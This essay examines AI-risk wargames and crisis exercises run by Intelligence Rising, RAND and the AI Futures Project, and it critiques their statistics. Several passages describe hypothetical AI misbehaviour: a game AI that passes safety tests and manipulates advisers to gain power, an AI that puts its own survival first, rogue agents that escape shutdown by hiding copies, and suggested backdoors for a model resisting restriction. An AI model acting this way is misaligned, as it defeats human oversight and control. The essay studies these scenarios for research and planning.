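The player in charge of China had played before and had asked for the role in order to outmanoeuvre the others, who were taking a course on AI safety. The player expected them to be kind people who wanted a happy ending. China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four, and the player knew that a three-point lead held for a full turn would win. The player therefore built up China's cyber power in secret while negotiating politely about safety.

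As China came close to winning, the American government told Alphabet that it would ignore cyber-weapons research, which the treaty banned. Alphabet went further and began work on AI with human-level decision-making. Its player was worried that a company nobody was playing would get there first. The player wanted to keep the research secret but did not understand how secret research worked, so everyone saw it. The American players had already used both their actions for the turn and could not stop Alphabet.

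China's player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator said, in a private call, that the rest of the world would condone military force. China then attacked Alphabet's servers and its headquarters in California. This left Alphabet with only one die to roll in its attempt to develop AGI, which failed. China won control through its cyber power, spent years checking the safety of its own system and then launched it successfully.

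This game included espionage, a broken agreement, a company racing ahead and an attack on the leader in AI. Players made all the important decisions, but a scoring rule steered China towards cyber power, a misunderstood rule exposed Alphabet, a limit on actions left the American government unable to act, and a remark from the facilitator suggested the use of force. A tally of events would leave out these influences and record only that the side behind in AI had attacked.

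The accounts also differ. In the facilitator's version, the United States responded to the attack with nuclear weapons, but none of the three players mentions this. If the facilitator and the players can remember a game so differently within days, recollections of games from three years earlier need even more caution.

### No team waited

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team in the games they observed chose to delay deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator had explicitly offered the deploying team that choice in almost all games.

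If the 43 games were independent trials of the same decision, and each team had a probability *p* of delaying, the chance of seeing no delays would be (1 − *p*)^43. That falls to 5% when *p* is 6.7%, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 7%. The usual shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials (3/43) gives the same answer.

The real bound is higher, because some games ended before anyone had RTAI, for example when a team won through cyber power. If only 30 games reached the decision (an invented figure), the bound would be about 10%. If only the 17 games with written forms counted, it would be at least 16%. The games were also not independent, because they shared rules and facilitators and drew their players from a fairly small social world. Playing another hundred games under the same conditions would lower the bound on how often people delay in Intelligence Rising, but it wouldn't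 reveal anything more about how often real companies would delay.

The timing of the decision also discourages delay. A team usually gets RTAI near the end of the game, and if it postpones its launch on the last turn, it finishes without having won, whereas a real company could launch later. The slides for Intelligence Rising include no reward for holding back. Players choosing at random between launching and delaying would delay about half the time, so the absence of delays does reflect what players wanted, but the rules gave them strong reasons to want to launch.

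One of the American players in the online game described this pressure. The player supported Alphabet's gamble on AGI but later regretted it, having realised that any other team's victory was better than destruction for everyone. But acting on that thought would have spoiled a competitive game, and the player wished for a version that all the teams could win together.

In some games, players did agree to pause development before AGI or CAIS to allow time to verify safety. The facilitators say these pauses often prevented a catastrophe, but consider them perhaps less realistic. Stopping may be easier before anyone has the finished system, because nobody has to give up a prize already within reach. But a team that pauses earlier also has turns left to win, so the rules could explain the players' caution equally well.

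China's victory in the online game further complicates the finding, because the team spent years on safety checks before full deployment, which most people would call a delay. The facilitators may not have counted it because China had already beaten its rivals and lost nothing by waiting. If so, the finding applies only to teams that still had rivals to fear, which is consistent with the idea that competition causes the haste.

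The Paris game ended similarly with different people. Its 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers. TIME reports that in one turn, with human-level systems within reach, no team put any resources into safety. The moderator told them that a catastrophe was inevitable unless they found a way to work together. They kept racing, and one team eventually launched a system without being sure that it was safe. It escaped human control and killed everyone. The players' response to the warning makes it less likely that players rush only because they have overlooked the danger. But the game isn't an independent replication, because Gruetzemacher moderated it and, as TIME points out, it assumed that very powerful AI would arrive within a few years and would probably be dangerous.

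The games show that people who know about the risks will take them when competing under rules that favour speed. Axios's 2025 claim that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition is therefore too strong. To learn whether the competition or the rules matter more, someone would have to change one rule and keep the rest the same. For example, half the groups could play with a victory that all teams can share, and half without.

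Players have altered the game in ways that would help with this. One posted a home-made version, *agi development role playing game*, in which every group has its own secret goals and naming a winner is optional. In that version, a company whose goals included survival could succeed by waiting. The game also adds a fifth group, AI safety researchers. The post describes the rules but reports no results.

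### The facilitators' own reservations

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list many of the study's weaknesses themselves. Existing facilitators recruit new ones through their professional networks, and the three in the study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. The players tended to be young, educated and well off, and most games took place in Europe or North America. Many players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, and even Americans found it hard to switch between a Democratic and a Republican president. The facilitators could not tell whether confident players were accurate. When players portray China as careful about safety, the portrayal may therefore reflect what Western students of AI expect from China more than how China would act.

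Another weakness is the choice of actors. The game follows large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups, which built many of the most innovative systems of the period, appear only as outside shocks. The facilitators defend the small cast by citing early free-form games in which they tried other teams. Players who could neither build advanced AI nor govern it directly had few options and rarely changed the outcome. However, the same designers decided what those players could achieve, so a small country may have been powerless partly because the designers gave it no useful moves.

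Gruetzemacher and colleagues think their reflections will prove useful despite these limitations, which they ask readers to keep in mind. They would also like other teams to design and run games about AI so that people can compare the lessons. Their claim to usefulness is fair for findings that don't depend on how often something happens. A company that learns that informed players repeatedly forgot to protect model weights can check its own security without knowing how often real spies steal them. But a government would need another kind of evidence to estimate how likely a Chinese attack on an American laboratory is.

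## Crisis exercises with officials and games about superintelligence

No government body arranged any of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, so they offer little evidence about how officials would handle an AI crisis. RAND, where the two Cold War games of the 1950s began, now runs a series of AI exercises that current and former American officials attend. The organisers write every event in advance, and the players discuss how to respond. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, runs a longer game in which most events follow from the players' own moves and one person plays the AI. Its players have included AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists.

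### How RAND runs an exercise

In 1995, RAND began studying information warfare with its "Day After" method, which it had already used to study nuclear proliferation. According to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*, researchers ran six versions of a crisis over five months and refined their ideas after each one. The crisis was set around 2000 and involved an Iranian threat to Saudi Arabia.

The current series is about AGI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain the format in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Each exercise takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who don't need to prepare. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments agree on what to recommend to the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who runs the meeting. Whoever plays the Treasury Secretary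 represents the Treasury's interests but doesn't have to imitate a real Treasury Secretary.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public information about a crisis, and they can ask questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, which of its staff's options it should choose, and what might follow. In the second turn, the expert returns with news, which usually makes things worse, and the group discusses the crisis again. At the end, the facilitator asks the players to judge their advice in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it or reduced the damage.

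The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future. Players assume that politics, technology and the weak points of computer systems are the same as today unless the briefing states otherwise.

A notetaker listens for "key issues", the judgements on which the group's decisions depend. They also record "capabilities" that players wish the government had and "playbooks" (plans that somebody should have written beforehand), including any that the players only imply. RAND's analysts compare the notes from several runs and write an after-action report on what the groups decided and what the organisers learned.

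Smith and colleagues doubt that the American government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want officials to have plans ready. The two-hour format lets them collect ideas from many people. RAND's Rich Girven wrote in October 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises with nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. The short format also limits the depth of discussion, because 13 people sharing two hours equally can each speak for only about nine minutes, and briefings reduce that further.

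### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It opens with a cyberattack across the United States on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. In Los Angeles, 26 people are dead, and other countries report similar attacks. The players have to advise the president even though the intelligence agencies can't tell who is responsible.

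A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

The four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 participants. In total, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. All 11 people in the last group were officials, while the third group had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. The officials came from bodies such as the State Department, the Treasury and the intelligence agencies, and some had been deputy secretaries. The results therefore reflect the views of a mixed group in which officials were the minority.

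In the first turn, all the groups argued about who had attacked, because their answer determined what they wanted to do, including whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. They were also unsure whether more attacks were coming, which made them favour more aggressive action. Some looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

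Shutting down machines was difficult because participants didn't know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could order a coordinated shutdown, or how much a shutdown would damage the economy and society. They wanted a list of the infrastructure to disconnect first. They also saw that the government would need the companies that make and operate the machines, many of them foreign. Some suggested physical off switches, since an attacker might disable software ones. Two groups that discussed such switches while backcasting raised concerns about security and civil rights.

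In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI agents but was unsure how. Ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. Participants wanted to capture and study copies of the AI, find out where it came from and whether its release was an accident, and understand its motives well enough to communicate with it. They also asked for rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in computer networks, and for ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. In all four groups, at least some people thought that defending against AI would require AI, and wanted a plan for continuing to develop it during an attack.

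Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do, and neither reached agreement. Some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Smith and colleagues single out three priorities: the ability to analyse AI and cyberattacks quickly, infrastructure that can survive an attack, and a detailed response plan. Many participants thought that without these, a government might find it nearly impossible to respond effectively to AI agents that had spread so widely.

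### What the briefing produced

The next table sets some of the groups' requests beside what the organisers had told them.

| What participants wanted | Groups that raised it | What they had learned from the organisers |
|---|---|---|
| To know who was behind the attack | All four | Nobody knows who is responsible |
| To shut down dangerous machines selectively | All four | Vehicles, drones and robots are under attack, and a shutdown is one option |
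| Ways to attack the AI agents | All four | The agents are spreading and taking over factories |
| Backups for essential services | All four | The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide |
| A private channel to China about rogue AI | All four | The crisis is global |
| Plans for guiding the public | Two | People have died and services have failed |
| Communications that the agents can't intercept or block | One | The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide |

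Every group asked for the attacker's identity, which the organisers had withheld, so the demand for better attribution is largely a product of the exercise's rules. The rogue AI was also an assumption. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into the risk of the loss of control", so the exercise can't show whether such a loss is likely. Participants' requests for capabilities and playbooks partly reflect the notetakers' instructions to look for them.

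We can learn more about the players from requests that only some groups made, because all the groups had received nearly the same information. Secure communications are the clearest example. In the second turn, every group recommended large-scale coordination with companies and other countries, but participants in only one pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the networks they would use to coordinate. A government can check whether its own plans rely on networks that an AI may have compromised. The comparison between groups is imperfect because the organisers made small changes to the scenario and the prepared options between runs to sharpen the discussion.

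Four groups are also too few to show how common a view is. An issue that came up in all four exercises might come up in only 47% of all possible exercises, by the same kind of calculation as for the teams that never delayed RTAI. For an issue that two of the four groups raised, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%. Smith and colleagues don't identify the two groups that discussed the public, so readers can't tell whether officials or analysts raised the subject.

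RAND plans to repeat the scenario with changes that would help answer some of these questions. In one version, players could already have the ability to trace an attack quickly. Whether they then agreed on a response would help show if attribution had been the obstacle. If they kept arguing, the investment players had asked for would be worth less than it seemed.

### The same format with other crises

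RAND's first published report in the series, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a game about a race with China. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says its own system has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for support.

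Although the players in this scenario had all heard the same briefing, they disagreed about what to do, and their positions followed their beliefs about AI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about dangers to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. The exercise can't settle who was right, but it shows that the players would need to find out how long an advantage from AGI would last.

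*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the published studies, with 119 participants in ten exercises. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus that an AI model designed, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants debated whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They considered better disease surveillance and early warning the most important capability to develop. Agreement among ten groups is stronger evidence than agreement among four. If all ten raised an issue, at least 74% of possible groups probably would too.

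The format has also spread to Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that RAND Europe developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an invented, government-backed AI model, for cyberattacks on a huge scale. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anybody can download, so any influence the government has over FlowGPT's developer is then of little use.

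Unlike in Robot Insurgency, the European groups' state had paid for and promoted the company whose model was causing the damage, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and harming a strategic asset. The European groups also spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis at all. Robot Insurgency leaves less room for that debate because it opens with 26 deaths. The European groups concluded that governments should agree in advance on thresholds for a national crisis.

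Groups facing three very different crises asked for technical help with AI. The Robot Insurgency groups wanted to analyse rogue agents, the Two Moonshots groups wanted to check whether a claim of AGI was true, and the European officials wanted to test FlowGPT without relying on its developer's word. Agreement among different people in different countries is better evidence that officials need this help than another run of the same scenario would be. However, all three scenarios present officials with a technical question they can't answer, and people in that position tend to ask for technical help. Organisers could find out how much officials value the help by giving each group a limited budget and making it choose between, say, AI analysts and backup power stations.

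### From written scenario to game

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a story about the near future published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of the research needed to build their successors. The story has two endings, one disastrous for humanity and one much better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work on scenario planning at OpenAI.

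Games came before the story as well as after it. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, experience from more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people informed the scenario. The page doesn't link any event in the story to a particular game, but one of the writers later cited the games when defending the story to a reader. In the better ending, a committee restricts a dangerous AI called Agent-4, and the reader doubted that Agent-4 would allow this. The writer had already considered this problem but kept the ending, partly because Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, and partly because trying to escape would be very risky. The reader then suggested other ways Agent-4 could have protected itself, such as planting a hidden way back into the company's network or letting a competitor steal its weights. The writer called this the best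 objection so far, but replied that none of it had happened in the project's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination.

That is weak support for the ending, because the AI in the story is far better at hacking than any player and could think of a strategy that no player did. The project's games could show that a plan is conceivable but couldn't rule one out.

The project had run the game more than 30 times when it wrote the page. A game takes about four hours, has 8 to 14 players and originally started in April 2027 of the story. At that point, an American company has just built an AI that writes software better than any human, and China has stolen the AI's weights. The organisers chose this moment because it was the last part of their story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They thought major government intervention was unlikely before then, but that governments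 would consider extreme measures afterwards, which is the period the game covers.

Players in Intelligence Rising often choose to steal weights, but these games start after the theft, so it is no evidence about what China would do. The organisers of these games also set the speed of AI progress, which helps to explain why most games end with superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). The game helped to shape the story that supplies its opening, so any resemblance between the two isn't independent confirmation of either.

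The organisers report that every game is different, though cyberattacks always occur. Sometimes Taiwan is invaded, sometimes governments fail to react and the leading company gains power over them, and a few games end in a third world war. The AI follows its makers' intentions in some games and pursues its own goals in others.

*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event listing from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes a later version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. Players take the roles of the American government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. A turn lasts about half an hour and represents one to three months, compared with two years in Intelligence Rising. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays everyone else, decides what happens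 when players' actions conflict, and rolls dice when the result is uncertain. Players should do what their actor would realistically do. This removes some of the pressure created by Intelligence Rising's victory rules, but gives players' expectations about each actor more influence.

### A person in the role of a superintelligence

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one of these games. His account, *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a dozen people around a conference table, including a president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. Adler first rolled dice to decide what the AI valued. The game leaves this to chance because researchers don't yet know how to give an AI reliably good values. The dice produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

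The dice determined whether the AI was dangerous, and Adler, who played it, decided how it acted on its values. The AI became more capable every round, but Adler points out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than its human player could. A facilitator can compensate by letting an ordinary plan succeed, but then the AI's power depends on the facilitator's opinion of superintelligence. Organisers can also replace the human player with an AI, as CSIS did in July 2026 in *Red Kraken*, where an AI agent played Beijing against members of two committees of the US House of Representatives.

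It is also hard to decide how many AIs one person should play. In one game, the AI player ran several versions of the same AI with different system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model), and these versions often came into conflict. When people at an American company fought for control, it mattered who could reach the computers and write those instructions. A reader of an account of the game thought it still simplified too much, because the real world would contain thousands or millions of AIs with separate goals. An organiser replied that computing power in the game was very unevenly distributed. One company's AIs began as about 20% of the world's AI population and at one point made up more than half, and the five largest groups controlled roughly 90% of the computing power. Those figures make it reasonable to represent the world with a few AIs, but the organisers chose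 them, and cheaper or more widely available chips would weaken the argument.

The same game showed how an AI with fairly moderate goals might avoid detection. It wanted power but had ethical limits. The companies tested mainly for outrageous behaviour, which those limits ruled out, so it passed. It then gained influence as an adviser, because every important actor needed AI advice to keep up, and it used disagreements between people to advance its own aims. One player doubted that real systems would be so persuasive, but the weakness in the tests doesn't depend on persuasion, and developers can look for it in their current tests.

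*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes another game about superintelligence, in which well-known AI thinkers and current or former officials faced an AI that had openly gone rogue. They did what many of RAND's participants had wanted to do and shut it down around the world, by unplugging the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that the copy would outmanoeuvre everyone and that they had lost.

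RAND's exercise ends before the players learn whether a shutdown works. In this game they did learn, but the outcome rested on their own judgement of what a hidden superintelligence could do. A group that thought such an AI would be helpless without large data centres might have made the same moves and concluded that it had won. The delay is more useful evidence, because any government can ask how long a shutdown would take without first agreeing on how clever the AI is.

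### Two variants of the same game

The AI Futures Project also changes the conditions of its game. In a variant similar to one called "Plan A", the American government is more capable and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality, and it leads an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible. In "Optimal China", China is the more capable and worried country, and it wants to prevent both human extinction and American dominance. The other human players act as they expect their actors to behave. One person played a game of each kind. Humanity paused AI and won easily in the first, but the AIs won easily in the second.

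The player attributed this to bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States can continue a race it will probably win, so China is glad to accept almost any agreement that gives it a share of the benefits. China has nothing comparable to offer an American government that doesn't fear losing control of AI. In the game, China couldn't even persuade Brazil, an economic partner, to support its proposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, though it had little time because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence.

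The explanation is plausible, but two games can't confirm it. The players were different, and the AI's randomly chosen goals may have been too. If humanity won half of all games whichever country took the lead, a win in the first game and a loss in the second would happen by chance one time in four. With three games of each variant, the chance that every result fitted the same pattern would be 1 in 64. Six four-hour games with 12 players each would take 288 player-hours, about a fifth of the time RAND's players had spent by October 2025.

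Open play can also produce an idea that can be checked without playing again. In the Optimal China game, missile strikes destroyed many data centres, and Taiwan's chip factories immediately became more important. If Taiwan's factories add 3% to the world's computing power each month and strikes destroy half of the existing computers, the same monthly output then adds 6%, so whoever controls Taiwan can change the balance of power twice as fast. This conclusion follows from arithmetic whatever the players were like, but planners may not have thought of it before the game.

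### A game for the animal movement

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to play the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, which its organisers call the first wargame about AGI and animal welfare. It tested whether the movement's usual strategies would still work if AI advanced quickly and international tensions rose. The organisers chose people who could influence the movement's direction and gave them roles that suited their knowledge.

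Governments repeatedly set animal welfare aside to deal with threatening moves by great powers and shocks to the food supply. Campaigners tried to mobilise large numbers of people, but political crackdowns made this difficult, and governments facing the risk of war worried more about unrest than about the campaigners' demands.

The game's rules included geopolitical stress, so its effect on the campaign is partly a product of those rules. The game suggests that a strategy based on mass protest is fragile if war or food shortages come, though it doesn't show that AI will bring either. The people who concluded that the strategy was fragile are the ones who would have to change it. They also had reason to give animals more attention than real governments would, so it is striking that the cause still lost out.

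Intelligence Rising leaves out groups like these because they rarely change the outcome. But an organisation with little influence over AI may still need to know how AI could affect its own work, and a game can be worth playing for that purpose even if the organisation doesn't change the outcome.

### Fixed events and open play

The two main formats suit different questions. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so nothing a group recommends in the first turn can prevent the events of the second. A group that isolates every data centre and a group that prepares for war with China both learn a week later that rogue AI agents have spread around the world. Their discussions can be compared because both groups face the same problem at the same point. But neither group learns whether its first decision was a good one, and no other player reacts to it. If the president threatens China in the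 first turn, for example, no player can respond as China by mobilising its forces.

In the AI Futures Project's game, a threat may lead to a counter-threat, a secret deal or a missile strike on a data centre, and the players have to deal with the consequences. After two or three turns, however, one group may be negotiating a pause while another is fighting over Taiwan, so comparing their views on safety testing would make little sense. The facilitator also has to rule on every unusual plan within minutes. One player felt they had learned about as much from an hour and a half of a similar game from elsewhere as from more than six hours of an AI Futures game. In both, the player wished that creative strategies could get an accurate response instead of the facilitator's quick decision.

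A government that wants to know whether its departments would agree on a response should use fixed events and several groups, and record who said what. If it wants to find out how its response could go wrong, it needs opponents who can exploit that response. It could also combine the formats by giving ten groups the same opening crisis, collecting their first decisions before anybody reacts, and then letting each game develop freely. It could then compare the first decisions across groups and see from the later play which ones the other side could exploit.

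## How trust, governance and geopolitics affect one another in play

A treaty on AI can fail because the signatories distrust each other, because nobody can check what they are doing, or because one of them elects a new government. Analysts tend to study these causes one at a time. In a scenario game they all turn up in the same afternoon, and the effect of one may depend on the level of another. Statisticians call this an interaction effect. The following table gives invented chances that a treaty holds:

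| | No inspections | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | 80% | 90% |
| Low trust | 20% | 70% |

Inspections raise the chance by 10 percentage points when trust is high and by 50 when it is low. Averaging the two gives an effect of 30 points, which is wrong in both cases.

Forecasting each factor separately also leaves out how one affects another. Suppose two forecasters correctly put the chance of high trust and the chance of inspections at 50% each. The treaty's prospects still depend on how trust and inspections are related. If they are unrelated, the treaty has a 65% chance of holding. If inspections happen only where trust is high, perhaps because states that distrust each other refuse to let inspectors in, the chance is 55%. If states bother with inspections only where trust is low, it is 75%.

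Inspections help most between rivals who distrust each other, but these rivals are the least likely to agree to them. Players of Intelligence Rising repeatedly faced this problem.

### Secret moves and national blocs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in most games, teams secretly used underhand tactics while publicly condemning the same behaviour in others. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI until the necessary safety research is complete, then secretly continues to advance it.

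Deception like this can weaken later agreements. A team that discovers, perhaps by spying, that a partner has lied trusts the partner's next promise less, or starts a secret project of its own as insurance. By the time both governments want a deal, often near the end of the game, they have little time left and no record of kept promises. These late negotiations usually failed to satisfy both states. Even when players hurriedly drafted an agreement, someone often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or war. Players had the best chance of a good ending when they recognised the problem early and built trust over several game years.

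Trust between governments also depends on how well each controls its companies. In play, American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. An American company could therefore break an agreement that Washington was trying to keep, and Beijing would have trouble telling whether the company or the government was responsible.

The teams tended to form national blocs. The Chinese government and company players spent most of their turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. American government players spent the early turns trying to win over the American companies, which often wanted favourable regulation in return. In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for resources or friendlier policy. Late in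 the game, China often nationalised its company, while the United States more often formed a public-private partnership, which tended to leave the final decision to deploy RTAI with the company.

Players chose to form the blocs, but the closeness of the Chinese teams may reflect what mostly Western players believe about Chinese companies. The contrast over nationalisation came more from the facilitators, who made an American team pass extra checks when it tried to nationalise a company. These checks represented opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. They are realistic, but the facilitators' conclusion that China generally coordinated its own side more successfully partly reflects their own rulings.

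Players also lied deliberately, since a team moving at random would rarely pursue in secret the research it had just promised to stop. But players know the rules allow secret moves, so they can distrust each other before anyone has lied. Facilitators may also overestimate the damage from deception, because they see every lie, while players learn of some only in the debrief. Organisers could measure the damage by asking players each turn how much they trust every other team, and by running some games without secret moves.

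### Weak verification and defection

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, and defections were common in those games. When the facilitator used the defection check, they secretly asked each party whether it would cheat and hinted at how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research resources cheated.

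Treaties can be broken often even if each team usually keeps its promises. If four parties sign and each has a 16% chance of cheating, there is a 50% chance that at least one does. These defections still matter, because one strong developer that cheats may be enough to defeat the treaty's purpose.

The game's rules partly create the link between weak verification and cheating, because the facilitator tells players when cheating is easy and the secret question reminds them that they could do it. But the players decided how much verification to set up beforehand. They rarely prioritised audits of AI laboratories, an obvious response to widespread deception, though the limit of two actions per turn also discourages audits. To find out how often teams cheat without a prompt, organisers could drop the secret question in half the games and let teams cheat through an ordinary secret move.

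### A new president and an old promise

American elections connect domestic politics with trust abroad. In the turn before an election, the American team may use its actions solely to help the president's party win. A die roll, adjusted for factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign attempts to interfere, then decides the result. If the presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican, the team's next actions often break with the earlier strategy. A Chinese team that slowed its research because it trusted the old president's promise has lost two years and has good reason to discount the new president's offers.

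Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that these transitions were usually very disruptive to trust and agreements and tended to end badly for the world. An election could also change how much freedom American companies had, since players often decided this along party lines.

The rules produce much of the instability. If each election has an even chance of changing the party in power, there is a 75% chance that power will change hands at least once during a treaty that spans two elections. The game has no rule for replacing China's leaders, so it is unsurprising that the facilitators found China more consistent.

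Who plays the president also matters. A player who has to switch parties mid-game may exaggerate the difference to show that the president has changed. Portrayals of Republican presidents also varied widely. The facilitators think this reflects real uncertainty about what such a president would do, and they take it as further evidence that American political stability matters for AI risk. That inference is weak, because the players were mostly young and highly educated, and the variation could come from their own views of Republicans.

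Joe Biden was president for most of the study period, so in games that began in the present, the first change of party was normally from Democrat to Republican. It is therefore hard to tell from these games whether a change to a Republican president disrupts agreements more than any other change of party would. Organisers could find out by choosing the starting party at random.

### Attacking a safe project

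Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety efforts end in failure because the state that was behind started a conflict to prevent its rival's launch. It expected a successful launch to make the rival dominant for good and to impose the rival's values. Better safety work should reassure a state that might attack the leader because it fears an accident, but it did not remove this other fear.

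An invented example shows why safety alone may not stop a state that is behind from attacking the leader. The state values a disaster at 0, full independence in a world with safe AI at 100, and attacking, with all the risks, at 30. The next table shows the value it expects if it leaves the leader alone.

| Chance that the leader's system is safe | With a credible guarantee of autonomy (a safe launch is worth 90) | Without one (a safe launch is worth 20) |
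|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27: attack | 6: attack |
| 60% | 54: don't attack | 12: attack |
| 100% | 90: don't attack | 20: attack |

With the guarantee, raising safety from 30% to 60% prevents the war. Without it, even a perfectly safe system leads to an attack.

The facilitators came to think that agreements protecting the autonomy of both democratic and non-democratic states are critical, and often necessary, for the best outcomes. Over the years they also grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if Western states kept their autonomy.

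Such a guarantee is hard to make credible, as they acknowledge. Once a state has RTAI, it may have little reason to keep its promise. The parties might build limits into their AI systems, but then each would have to let the other inspect its most secret projects. They would also have to agree on what autonomy means. If China allowed Western states to govern themselves but not to develop their own RTAI, those states might depend on a Chinese system that follows Chinese rules on censorship. Some governments also have aims, such as China's claim to Taiwan, that conflict with any general guarantee.

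The players decided to attack, but the victory rules gave them a reason to. The facilitators report that when China won, its RTAI spread values that were very much Chinese. The game ends soon after a launch, so nobody plays through the years in which a defeated state might negotiate, adapt or recover, and a losing team has to judge its future by a short closing story.

The facilitators' greater acceptance of a Chinese victory also depends on how players portrayed China. Players made it at least as careful about safety as the United States, and a Chinese victory often came with low safety risks. The case for accepting one would be weaker if the real Chinese government proved less careful. The facilitators also haven't shown that guarantees are necessary, because they don't give counts of good and bad endings with and without them. Organisers could test this by promising half the groups that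 the losing state will keep its independence and seeing whether attacks become rarer.

### Who was behind the attack?

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, participants' preferred response to a cyberattack depended on who had launched it. Smith and colleagues report that if China was responsible, participants considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants thought a broad coalition might be necessary and wanted China in it. If a rogue AI was responsible, participants wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks before the AI could spread.

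Participants considered confrontation and cooperation incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the South China Sea while asking for its help with a global emergency. Estimating the probability that China is responsible does not remove this problem, because a president who hears that it is 60% must still choose between confrontation and cooperation.

The organisers' scenario created the uncertainty and already included military options against the suspected states, but it was the participants who judged that confrontation and cooperation exclude each other. Because no one played China, a group could recommend confrontation in the first turn and cooperation a week later without finding out whether China would still talk. The groups wanted a private channel to China, so they may have hoped that some cooperation could survive a confrontation.

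RAND could test this by adding a Chinese team to the second turn. Half the Chinese teams would be told that American forces had mobilised against them the week before, and half would be told that the Americans had waited. All the teams would then receive the same request for help. If the teams facing a mobilisation were almost as willing to help as the others, a president could take more military precautions before knowing who was responsible.

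### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, so several together can describe an interaction effect. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

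The risk fell back to 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. AI companies would protect their models against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's restrictions, and the law would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 points of risk in a world where AI gives people this ability. In a world without it, they could remove at most 0.3 points, because that is the total risk.

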